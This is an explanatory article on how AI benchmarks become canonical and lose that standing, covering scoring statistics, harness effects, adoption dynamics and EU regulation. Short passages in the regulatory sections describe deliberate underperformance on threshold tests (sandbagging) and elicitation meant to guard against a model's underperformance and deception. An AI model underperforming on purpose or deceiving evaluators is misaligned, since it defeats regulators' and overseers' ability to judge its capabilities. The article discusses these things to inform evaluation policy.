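# Canonical AI benchmarks: how an evaluation becomes the standard and how it loses that standing

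## What is a canonical benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be arithmetic problems, graduate-level chemistry questions, software bugs to fix, or small puzzle games. Researchers have compared learning programs this way for decades. Today the companies that build large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, publish a table of benchmark scores with almost every new model. The table appears in the release report, which may be an announcement, a model card or a system card.

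Most benchmarks attract little notice. A few become canonical, meaning that most developers report them and most readers expect to see them, whether or not anyone requires it. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers who treat a dataset as the standard come to equate higher scores on it with progress in the field and overlook the many judgments that went into building it.

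### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's tasks are individual questions or problems, called test items in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Some benchmark makers publish all their items, while others keep a held-out test, a set of items hidden from the public and model developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

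Most items are stored with a reference answer. Coding tests usually use automatic checks instead, and any program that passes them counts as correct. The grader, which decides whether a reply is correct, can be a line of code that compares two numbers. When many different answers would be acceptable, the grader is often a second language model that follows a written marking scheme, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". NAAIMES advises evaluators to check such a judge against human markers on a representative sample.

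The harness is the software around the model, consisting of the prompts, tools, memory, time limits and grading code. The metric combines hundreds of separate marks into one figure, usually the share of correct answers. Some benchmarks give credit if any one of several attempts succeeds, which measures something different. A leaderboard ranks the results.

An invented question shows how these fit together. Suppose a benchmark holds 500 word problems, and number 212 asks for the average speed of a train that leaves at 14:10, arrives at 16:40 and covers 210 kilometres. The stored reference answer is 84. The harness wraps the question in a prompt that tells the model to show its working and put the final answer on the last line. It sends the prompt with a few settings, such as how much reasoning the model may do and how random its word choice is. The model returns several lines of working, ending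 with "84 km/h".

The evaluator must decide in advance how to treat the "km/h" in the reply. A grader that requires an exact match with "84" will mark the reply wrong, while one that strips out units will mark it right. The evaluator must also decide what to do when the model runs out of time and returns nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts missing outputs as incorrect, but another evaluator might send the question again.

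Suppose the grader strips units, so item 212 earns a 1. The harness runs the other 499 items, and 400 of the 500 replies earn a 1, so the metric gives 80%. The developer prints "80%" in its release report next to its rivals' scores, and a leaderboard copies the number. Item 212 contributed a fifth of a percentage point to that score, but readers can't reconstruct how unless the developer also publishes the prompt, the settings and the logs.

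### The sampling error of a score

Another 500 word problems of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. If the model would answer a share p of that pool correctly, each item is a 1 with probability p and otherwise a 0, and its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and p:

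standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice, the evaluator substitutes the observed score for p. For a score of 0.80 on 500 items, 0.80 × 0.20 is 0.16, dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root is 0.0179, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. SWE-bench Verified, a widely reported coding test, has 500 items. It would need 2,000 to halve the standard error.

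If a rival model scores 83% on the same 500 questions, the 3-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points when the two scores are treated as independent. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels out. If their item scores correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to about 3.4 points. The lead is still within that margin, but a release report would very likely print the higher score in bold.

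The formula rests on assumptions that real benchmarks often break. For example, it treats items as independent, but DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong at once. Miller found that the correct standard error on real DROP results was three times the naive one. The formula is also unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on the central limit theorem behind the formula, reports that on small datasets the resulting intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and its full title gives the limit as "a few hundred" items. In the extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero by the formula.

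The uncertainty in a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider universe of questions like them. The simple formula for the interval suits the wider universe. It gives too wide an interval for the fixed items, because nobody drew them at random and the only uncertainty left is variation in the model's answers from one attempt to the next. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence remains weak that one is better at such questions in general, which is what readers mostly want to know.

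*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a well-known dataset, that found no significant difference between the top three models.

### The harness is part of the standard

Sampling error covers only luck in the choice of questions. A change of harness can move a score by ten times the sampling error, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

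ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A language model cannot press buttons, so the harness describes each state of the game to it. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the model can reply with either text that contains the name of an available action or a structured message with exactly one action. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch in March 2026, the score for each level is the number of actions a capable human needed divided by the number the model needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level.

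ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows long it condenses the earlier part instead of dropping it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, of which these are four:

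| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that the press quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column, and they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 35.9 points. With the adapter and no reasoning at all, Astra scored far higher than it did with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. (The dip at low effort in the Standard column is odd. ARC Prize reports single runs and does not average, so some of it may be noise.)

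ARC Prize treats the 62.7% score from the Standard harness as the one to compare with other models' scores, calling that harness an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers." It says the adapter instead measures how well a model does with the tools its own developer built for it. The leaderboard now lists both results, each with its label.

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test some weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, it measured a rise in the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The complaint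 has some force because OpenAI uses those settings in its products, so a test without them measures a system that few customers would use.

There was also a good reason to use a bare harness. Before the launch, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a harness handcrafted for one known game. According to The Decoder, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the first score largely reflected the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness. General memory settings don't raise the same problem, and François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that harnesses built for the benchmark should not be allowed, while general settings open to every customer are fair. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, which he would accept as long as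 they state their settings and costs clearly.

Each score belongs to a model together with a harness, so 99.9% is a legitimate result and 62.7% is not the model's "true" ability. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, immediately made the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, a rise of about 55 points rather than the 92 implied by the coverage.

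### What kind of standard it is

OpenAI put its ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% in the opening text of its release report because readers would look for it, although no law required OpenAI to report it. A benchmark in this position is a de facto standard, meaning that it is a standard because people use it. By contrast, the law requires some tests. A carmaker in the European Union cannot sell a new model until that model passes a prescribed emissions test, and the authorities can change the test only by changing the rules, in public and from a stated date.

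Some official texts on AI testing also don't prescribe a specific test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as NAAIMES summarises it, calls for evaluations to be reproducible and both internally and externally valid. Many different benchmarks could meet those criteria.

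The organization that maintains a de facto standard writes and enforces its own rules. ARC Prize publishes a testing policy and has a panel of outside academics review it, which is more than the law requires. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's results page for Astra lists costs between $17,332 and $49,791 for each setting. The panel reviews the general approach and does not check every result.

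A canonical benchmark, which many developers report, is also distinct from a reference evaluation, whose result other parties use as the yardstick for their own claims or decisions. If a ministry bases a decision on a government laboratory's secret test of hacking ability, which no company includes in its release reports, that test is a reference evaluation but not a canonical benchmark. Conversely, every developer may keep reporting an old test that nobody bases decisions on. A benchmark can also be both. When TNW corrected its coverage of Astra, it judged OpenAI's claim against the run that ARC Prize had carried out with its Standard harness.

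### Retirement, deprecation and revocation

Three easily confused terms describe how a benchmark can lose its place. Retirement means that the maintainer stops posting new results and fixing errors, though the old scores stay up. Deprecation is a public statement that people should no longer use a benchmark, or part of it, for new evaluations. Revocation is the loss of standing, either through a formal deprecation or because influential users stop reporting or endorsing the test. OpenAI's withdrawal of support from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 is an example of revocation. A benchmark may lose standing because of errors in its items, contamination (test items or their answers in a model's training data), or saturation, when the best models score so near the ceiling that the test can no longer be used to distinguish them.

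These events can happen separately. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, contained offensive content, so its creators withdrew it and asked researchers to stop using it. Papers with Code, a site that catalogued datasets, put a warning at the top of the dataset's page. Few withdrawals are this clear. Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for deprecating a dataset, and they cite a study of six prominent retractions, three of which the creators did not explain. Researchers often keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it, and the results still appear in peer-reviewed papers.

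## How does a benchmark become the one everybody reports?

Researchers publish far more benchmarks than the field adopts, and many get only a result or two. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision from Papers with Code. Only 1,935 of them, about half, had results from three or more dates. The real share is probably higher, because Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample that the site held only a third of the record-setting results in the literature.

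The few benchmarks that become canonical tend to follow a similar route. A respected group publishes the test, and someone gets an early result that others want to beat. A leading developer reports its score in a release report, and rivals who want to compare themselves with it have to run the same test. Leaderboards and free software make the test easy to run. Eventually reviewers and journalists expect a score, and a developer that leaves it out has to explain why. The order varies, and some luck is involved.

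### What the popular ones have in common

Ott and colleagues looked for traits that separate popular datasets from neglected ones. From datasets whose first recorded results dated from 2018, they picked 20 of the most used and 20 of the least used and compared them on seven attributes, five of which are in the table. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if popular and unpopular datasets did not really differ.

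| Attribute | Most used | Least used | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own public leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Median number of task types | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Median number of component tests | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| First or last author at a top university or company | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Proposed as part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |

The leaderboard is the clearest difference, although having one may partly be a sign that the makers took care with the rest of the package too. The evidence on famous institutions is weaker than it looks, because it rests on ten datasets against four, and testing seven attributes at once gives a fair chance of a false positive. A strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007, and the p-value for institutions is well above that. The number of task types may also be a result of popularity, since researchers borrow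 well-known datasets for new purposes.

A larger study, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), supports the point about institutions. It matched 1,933 datasets to the employer of each dataset's last author and found that the dominant ones came from a handful of elite institutions. A famous name may attract users, or rich laboratories may be able to afford to build better datasets. Both explanations are plausible, and counting affiliations can't distinguish between them.

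Researchers also choose established tests for convenience, since the data, the scoring program and everybody's earlier results are already available. Koch and colleagues describe "black-box" software that lets people test an algorithm on a benchmark with minimal effort. Building a new dataset takes months, and the researcher then has no earlier results to compare with.

The habit was already strong before the current wave of AI. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) examined the papers from a leading conference, the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 papers with experiments, 55 used datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive, whose best-known collections describe irises and mushrooms. Thirty-four relied only on UCI data and artificially generated data. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.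 According to Wagstaff, reviewers did not ask why the authors had picked those datasets.

Wagstaff argued that even when researchers used the same data, they could not in practice compare their methods directly, because they split the data differently, chose different settings and reported different measures. If that is right, the convention survived for years without providing much of the direct comparison usually given as its main benefit. A familiar dataset was still the safe choice for an author, since no reviewer would object to it. By 2021 the expectation had grown stronger, and Koch and colleagues cited complaints that authors needed a record score on a well-established benchmark to get published at all.

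### ImageNet

ImageNet is the best-known example of the whole sequence. It is a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton presented in 2009. In an annual competition that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its answer was counted as an error if none of them matched the official label.

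In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The margin was startling because most vision researchers then worked with other methods. The result established the method's reputation and became the one everybody wanted to beat, which made ImageNet the benchmark on which researchers had to show that a new network was better. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution of the 2010s a triumph for benchmarking, with ImageNet as the leading case.

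ImageNet came from a famous institution and had an early result. It also had a competition, which doesn't fit easily with Ott and colleagues' finding that competitions make no difference. But they compared popular and unpopular datasets among 40 ordinary ones from a single year. A benchmark that takes over a field is an outlier, so an average may not describe its history.

ImageNet's makers intended it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers soon used it for other tasks. Koch and colleagues note that people now regularly use it to evaluate programs that generate images.

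ImageNet became the standard before anyone had checked its labels thoroughly. It had held that position for most of a decade when a 2020 audit, described in *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), found a mismatch between the labels and the goal of object recognition. Each photograph had one label, even if it showed several things. The labels depended largely on whether paid online workers said that a given object was visible, so a photograph's official label could name something in the background.

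### MMLU

The equivalent for language models was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It consists of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

MMLU came out when the field needed a harder test. Paullada and colleagues note that developers were already reporting "super-human" scores on GLUE, an older test of English. GPT-3 did better than chance on MMLU but still had most of the possible gains left to make. The test was also very easy to run, since the grader only has to compare one letter with another, and easy to report, since results on its 57 subjects are combined into one percentage.

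MMLU then became standard as developers included it in the reports they released with new models. DeepMind reported 60% for Gopher in 2021 and 67.5% for Chinchilla in 2022. When OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, MMLU was the first row of its table of academic benchmarks, with 86.4%. The same year Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, included MMLU in its public leaderboard. This gave small developers, whose models would never have been compared with OpenAI's, a ranking to compete in.

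In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% and set it beside GPT-4's 86.4%. Google had let its model work through each question 32 times before settling on an answer, while OpenAI's figure came from a plain prompt with five worked examples. With the plain prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which is below GPT-4. Google could have led with some other test, on which nobody would have disputed the method. It evidently thought a contested win on MMLU was worth more than a clean win elsewhere. (MMLU has since lost this position at the frontier, although some developers still report it.)

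### Why developers rarely switch on their own

Once a test is established, a better one may not displace it. Economists know this problem from technical standards. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed products such as telephones, which are worth more to each buyer when more people own them, in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Buyers have to guess which product others will choose, and if enough of them make the same guess, their guess will be right.

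A toy model shows how this applies to benchmarks. Suppose a test's value to a developer is its quality plus 4 times the share of developers who use it. The old test has quality 1 and the new one has quality 3. There are so many developers that one switching hardly affects the share. While everybody uses the old test, each developer gets 1 + 4 = 5. A developer who switches alone gets only 3, because the new test is better but there is nobody to compare results with. So everybody stays with the old test, even though each would get 3 + 4 = 7 if they all switched.

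Now let s be the share of developers that each one expects to find on the new test:

worth of the new test = 3 + 4s

worth of the old test = 1 + 4(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

The new test is the better choice when 3 + 4s > 5 − 4s, or s > 1/4.

| Expected share on the new test | Worth of the old test | Worth of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 4.6 |
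| 100% | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Each test's quality is the same in every row, and only the expectation changes. Since everybody makes the same calculation, they all stay when the expectation is below 25% and leave when it is above.

This is why the endorsement of a large developer matters. Suppose a company that accounts for 30% of the use that readers pay attention to moves first. The others then compare 4.2 for the new test with 3.8 for the old one, and they follow. The company risks dropping from 5 to 4.2 if the others don't follow, but it can expect to end up at 7. If a company with a 5% share moves first, the others compare 3.2 with 4.8 and stay with the old test, even though the small company has the same opinion of the new test as the large one and may have equally good reasons for it. OpenAI's backing helped SWE-bench Verified in this way before OpenAI turned against it.

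Expectations can change without any developer switching benchmarks. A credible announcement, or an agreement between several mid-sized developers, would be enough. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms which all prefer a new standard, and know this about one another, will all adopt it. They can get stuck when each is unsure how keen the rest are, because firms that only mildly favour the change all wait for someone else to begin. Talking solves the problem if their interests coincide, but Farrell and Saloner found that it can make things worse if they don't.

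The toy model also implies that wide use is weak evidence that a test is good, because developers can all settle on the worse of two tests. For any two tests, the tipping point is 1/2 minus an eighth of the difference in quality. If the new test has quality 0, which is worse than the old one, the tipping point rises to 5/8 but still exists. Developers who expect five-eighths of the others to adopt the worse test should adopt it too, and they all end up with 4 instead of 5.

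The same formula helps explain when replacements succeed. A test's quality falls as it saturates. If the old test drops from quality 1 to 0, the tipping point falls from a quarter to an eighth, so a smaller push is enough to replace it. A new test that is better by 4 points would win without any coordination. MMLU arrived when scores on its predecessors were nearing the maximum, so it needed a relatively small push to replace them.

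Benchmarks differ from telephones because developers can report two at once. A release report has space for a long table, and adding a row takes little effort. Lock-in is therefore weaker than in the toy model and applies mainly to the few scores that go in the headline. A new test can also gain users while the old one is still in place. A more serious problem is that the model gives every developer the same view of quality, even though a company that leads on the old test has a good reason to keep it. On Farrell and Saloner's analysis, discussion may not help when interests differ in this way.

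### How concentrated the use of benchmarks is

If this account is broadly right, a few datasets should get most of the use, and they do. Among all the datasets that Ott and colleagues found on Papers with Code, the top 10% in language were used by as many papers as the remaining 90%. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the rest. Part of this gap is due to age, since older datasets have had longer to collect users. But use was still very uneven when Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, which had all had the same time. Among those, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision matched the rest.

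Koch and colleagues asked whether concentration was increasing. They divided papers by task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, and for each task calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when papers use all the datasets in a task equally and 1 when they all use the same one. With n datasets, where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of times that papers used each of them and x̄ is the average, the formula is:

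G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. In an invented task, papers used five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times. The average is 20, and the differences between datasets add up to 480 when each pair counts twice. Dividing 480 by 2 × 25 × 20 gives 0.48, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite 0.41 for incomes in the United States and 0.63 for South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. After controlling for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration grew more slowly in language tasks than elsewhere, and in some versions of the analysis it did not grow at all.

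Another of their findings fits the coordination model closely. In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets originally made for a different task, even though researchers had created more datasets for most tasks than they had borrowed from other tasks. They may have chosen famous datasets over purpose-built ones because the famous ones were better made, but they also had an incentive to use a name that readers would recognise.

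The people who set records are also a fairly small group. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021) studied the communities behind 25 popular benchmarks. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, long-standing collaborations dominated the record scores, and most were between American or Asian universities and large companies such as Google or Facebook.

All of these figures describe academic papers from before ChatGPT. Release reports are more informative about the period since then. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 different benchmarks across them.

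It is harder to say how many of the 190 recurred. Akhtar and colleagues studied a benchmark from these documents only if it appeared in at least five of them. Their final sample contains 60 benchmarks, but that is not the number that met the threshold. They also removed tests that involve images or sound and tests without good leaderboard data, and they added others from elsewhere to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Still, the total of 190 shows that developers report a great many tests besides the canonical ones.

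Data from August 2026 suggest that the set of benchmarks everybody reports is small. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) gathered published scores for four frontier models, three mid-sized models and a group of Indian models. Only two of the seven general-purpose tests in their table have a score from all three groups. These are GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. (Their text counts only GPQA Diamond.) Even this slightly overstates the agreement, because the table gives the best score in each group, so a group can have a score for a test that only one of its models reports.

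Agarwal and Jain point out that Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the table, has no published score on several newer tests, so a reader can't tell whether it would do badly on them or whether its developer never ran them. A developer outside the leading group is at a disadvantage if it doesn't report scores on the current tests, but it has little influence on which tests those are.

### Shared tests and the charge of monoculture

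The best-known argument for shared tests comes from the statistician David Donoho. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he described the common task framework, crediting the linguist Mark Liberman. The framework requires public training data, competitors who work on the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on a held-out test. Donoho thought this arrangement explained much of the success of machine learning. Everyone can see at once whether an idea works, and a newcomer with a better method doesn't need to persuade anybody of the theory behind it.

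Most of the field dropped the referee. Hardt notes that statisticians prescribed keeping test data locked away, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. According to textbooks, repeatedly tuning systems against the same public test should produce scores that mean very little. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," Hardt writes, and much of his interest is in why they worked anyway.

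Koch and colleagues criticize current benchmarking practice but acknowledge several of its benefits. Rich institutions pay to collect and label the data, so others can take part without that expense. Agreement on a single measure also lets a large field decide quickly which contributions matter, without waiting for theory or peer review.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace what AI research gave up in exchange for measurable progress. By their account, AI researchers pursued many rival theories until the late 1980s, with generous government money and little oversight, but the results disappointed their funders. The US government then steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Researchers competed on how accurately their programs predicted the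 right answers in example datasets, which made progress easy to see and let talented people from other fields join quickly.

According to Koch and Peterson, the drawback was that the field stopped rewarding anything the benchmarks did not measure. On a leaderboard that ranks accuracy, a method gets no credit for being easier to explain, cheaper to run or better grounded in theory. From 2012 onwards, ever-larger neural networks scored best on the benchmarks, and other lines of research dwindled. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be highly productive but reduces diversity.

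It is unclear how much benchmarks contributed to this. Koch and Peterson themselves give a large role to computing power and to the technology companies that paid for it. A defender of benchmarks could add that ImageNet had the opposite effect in 2012. Most computer vision experts took little interest in neural networks until public scores on a common test forced them to take notice. A field that relied only on expert judgment might have taken much longer to do so. A shared test seems able to break one orthodoxy and then help entrench the next, because it rewards whichever method scores highest, regardless of where that method came from.

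It is also uncertain what the neglected approaches would have achieved with the same money and talent, and Koch and Peterson don't claim to know. They present the success of AI as a challenge to the common belief that science needs free exploration to advance. They think scaling has held the field back on explainability, ethical harms and energy use, and they object to this more than to the pace of progress on the tasks that benchmarks cover.

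There is better evidence that popular tests can miss what people need. Ott and colleagues describe how some of them had compared the tasks clinicians said they most wanted to automate with the medical datasets available for benchmarking. The clinicians' most urgent requests included help with documentation and administrative work, but there were no benchmarks for those tasks.

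## How do regulators and safety policies come to rely on particular tests?

Developers choose benchmarks mainly to compare themselves with rivals, while officials and safety teams need tests to decide whether a model may go on sale and under what safeguards. A faulty benchmark in a release report misleads readers about a product, but if regulators use the same benchmark to decide which models to examine, they may miss a dangerous one.

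Regulators and safety policies come to rely on tests in four ways. A law can call for benchmarks without specifying which ones, an agency can publish guidance on how to test, and a government institute can build and run its own tests. A company can also commit in its safety policy to stricter safeguards if tests produce certain results. These overlap, because the European Union's law relies partly on companies' own safety policies.

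### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls for benchmarks without naming any. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Their makers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks but does not have to adopt one, and until somebody does, each maker can largely choose its own metric. These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

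General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate rules. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, if it has "high impact capabilities". Evaluators should assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The article lists no benchmarks and sets no pass mark, but the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

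This presumption largely serves the purpose that a benchmark might have served. A developer can estimate the number of operations before testing the model, and can't lower the count by having the model answer badly. But the count doesn't measure ability directly, and a more efficient method can produce a stronger model with less computing. To allow for this, the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold and supplement the benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission says the 10²⁵ threshold is under review.

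The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations of its capabilities. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the EU market and the number of end users. The annex sets no threshold for benchmark scores, though it does for reach, where a high impact is presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

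Once a model is in the class, Article 55 obliges its provider to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not use the word "benchmark", and a provider could in principle comply with other kinds of test, so *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) slightly overstates the case when it cites the article as a leading example of regulations that mandate benchmarks.

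### A proposed threshold based on benchmarks

A more specific rule might combine scores from a varied set of tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose this in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Their examples are MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, GPQA Diamond, and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems).

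They take the weights from principal components analysis. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, and the analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The authority then picks a reference model, whose weighted sum becomes the threshold. An invented example with simple percentages shows how this would work:

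| Test | Weight | Reference model | New model | New model, holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.30 | 75 | 80 | 64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.30 | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| MATH, level 5 | 0.25 | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| HumanEval | 0.15 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| Weighted sum | | 68.5 | 74.8 | 66.4 |

The new model scores above the threshold, but it would fall below if its developer trained it to miss a fifth of the questions it could otherwise answer on the first two tests. Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but they may want low scores on these tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss measures against companies that deliberately make their models underperform.

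They also recommend a group of experts to oversee the choice of tests, and an update every six months. Even that schedule may be too slow, since San Joaquin and colleagues listed HumanEval as saturated in the summer of 2025, before the study came out in October. The proposal is only advice, and the text of Article 51 in force in late July 2026 still named no test.

### The code of practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code lists benchmarks as one suitable method, alongside red teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and studies of how much a model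 helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories choose which benchmarks to use.

The Code is stricter about how to run a test than about which test to run. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods (ways of getting a model to show its full ability) that guard against underperformance and deception by the model and match what a likely misuser could do. A signatory might give the model more computing time, better tools or further training. A provider that chose a suitable test but ran it with minimal tooling around the model could still fall short.

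Benchmark scores count most directly towards an exemption from outside evaluation. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed, and they can support that claim partly with comparable benchmark scores. The signatory selects the benchmarks, and here too a modest score saves it work.

Each signatory also writes its own safety framework, with risk tiers and criteria for which risks are acceptable, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. Much of the EU's system thus depends on thresholds that companies set, although officials can read them and object.

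The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. A provider that does not follow the Code must follow a harmonised standard or show that it complies by some other adequate means. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and providers that follow them are legally presumed to comply. If EU rules ever require a test by name, such a standard is a likely place for the requirement.

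### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 has allowed the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do it, instead of relying on the provider's results. They can do this only if the provider's documents are insufficient to judge compliance or the Office is investigating a systemic risk. Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards or the withdrawal of a model. Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

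Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, describes that access. The Commission can ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for whatever access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work, which helps protect a held-out test because the logs would give the provider a copy of the questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

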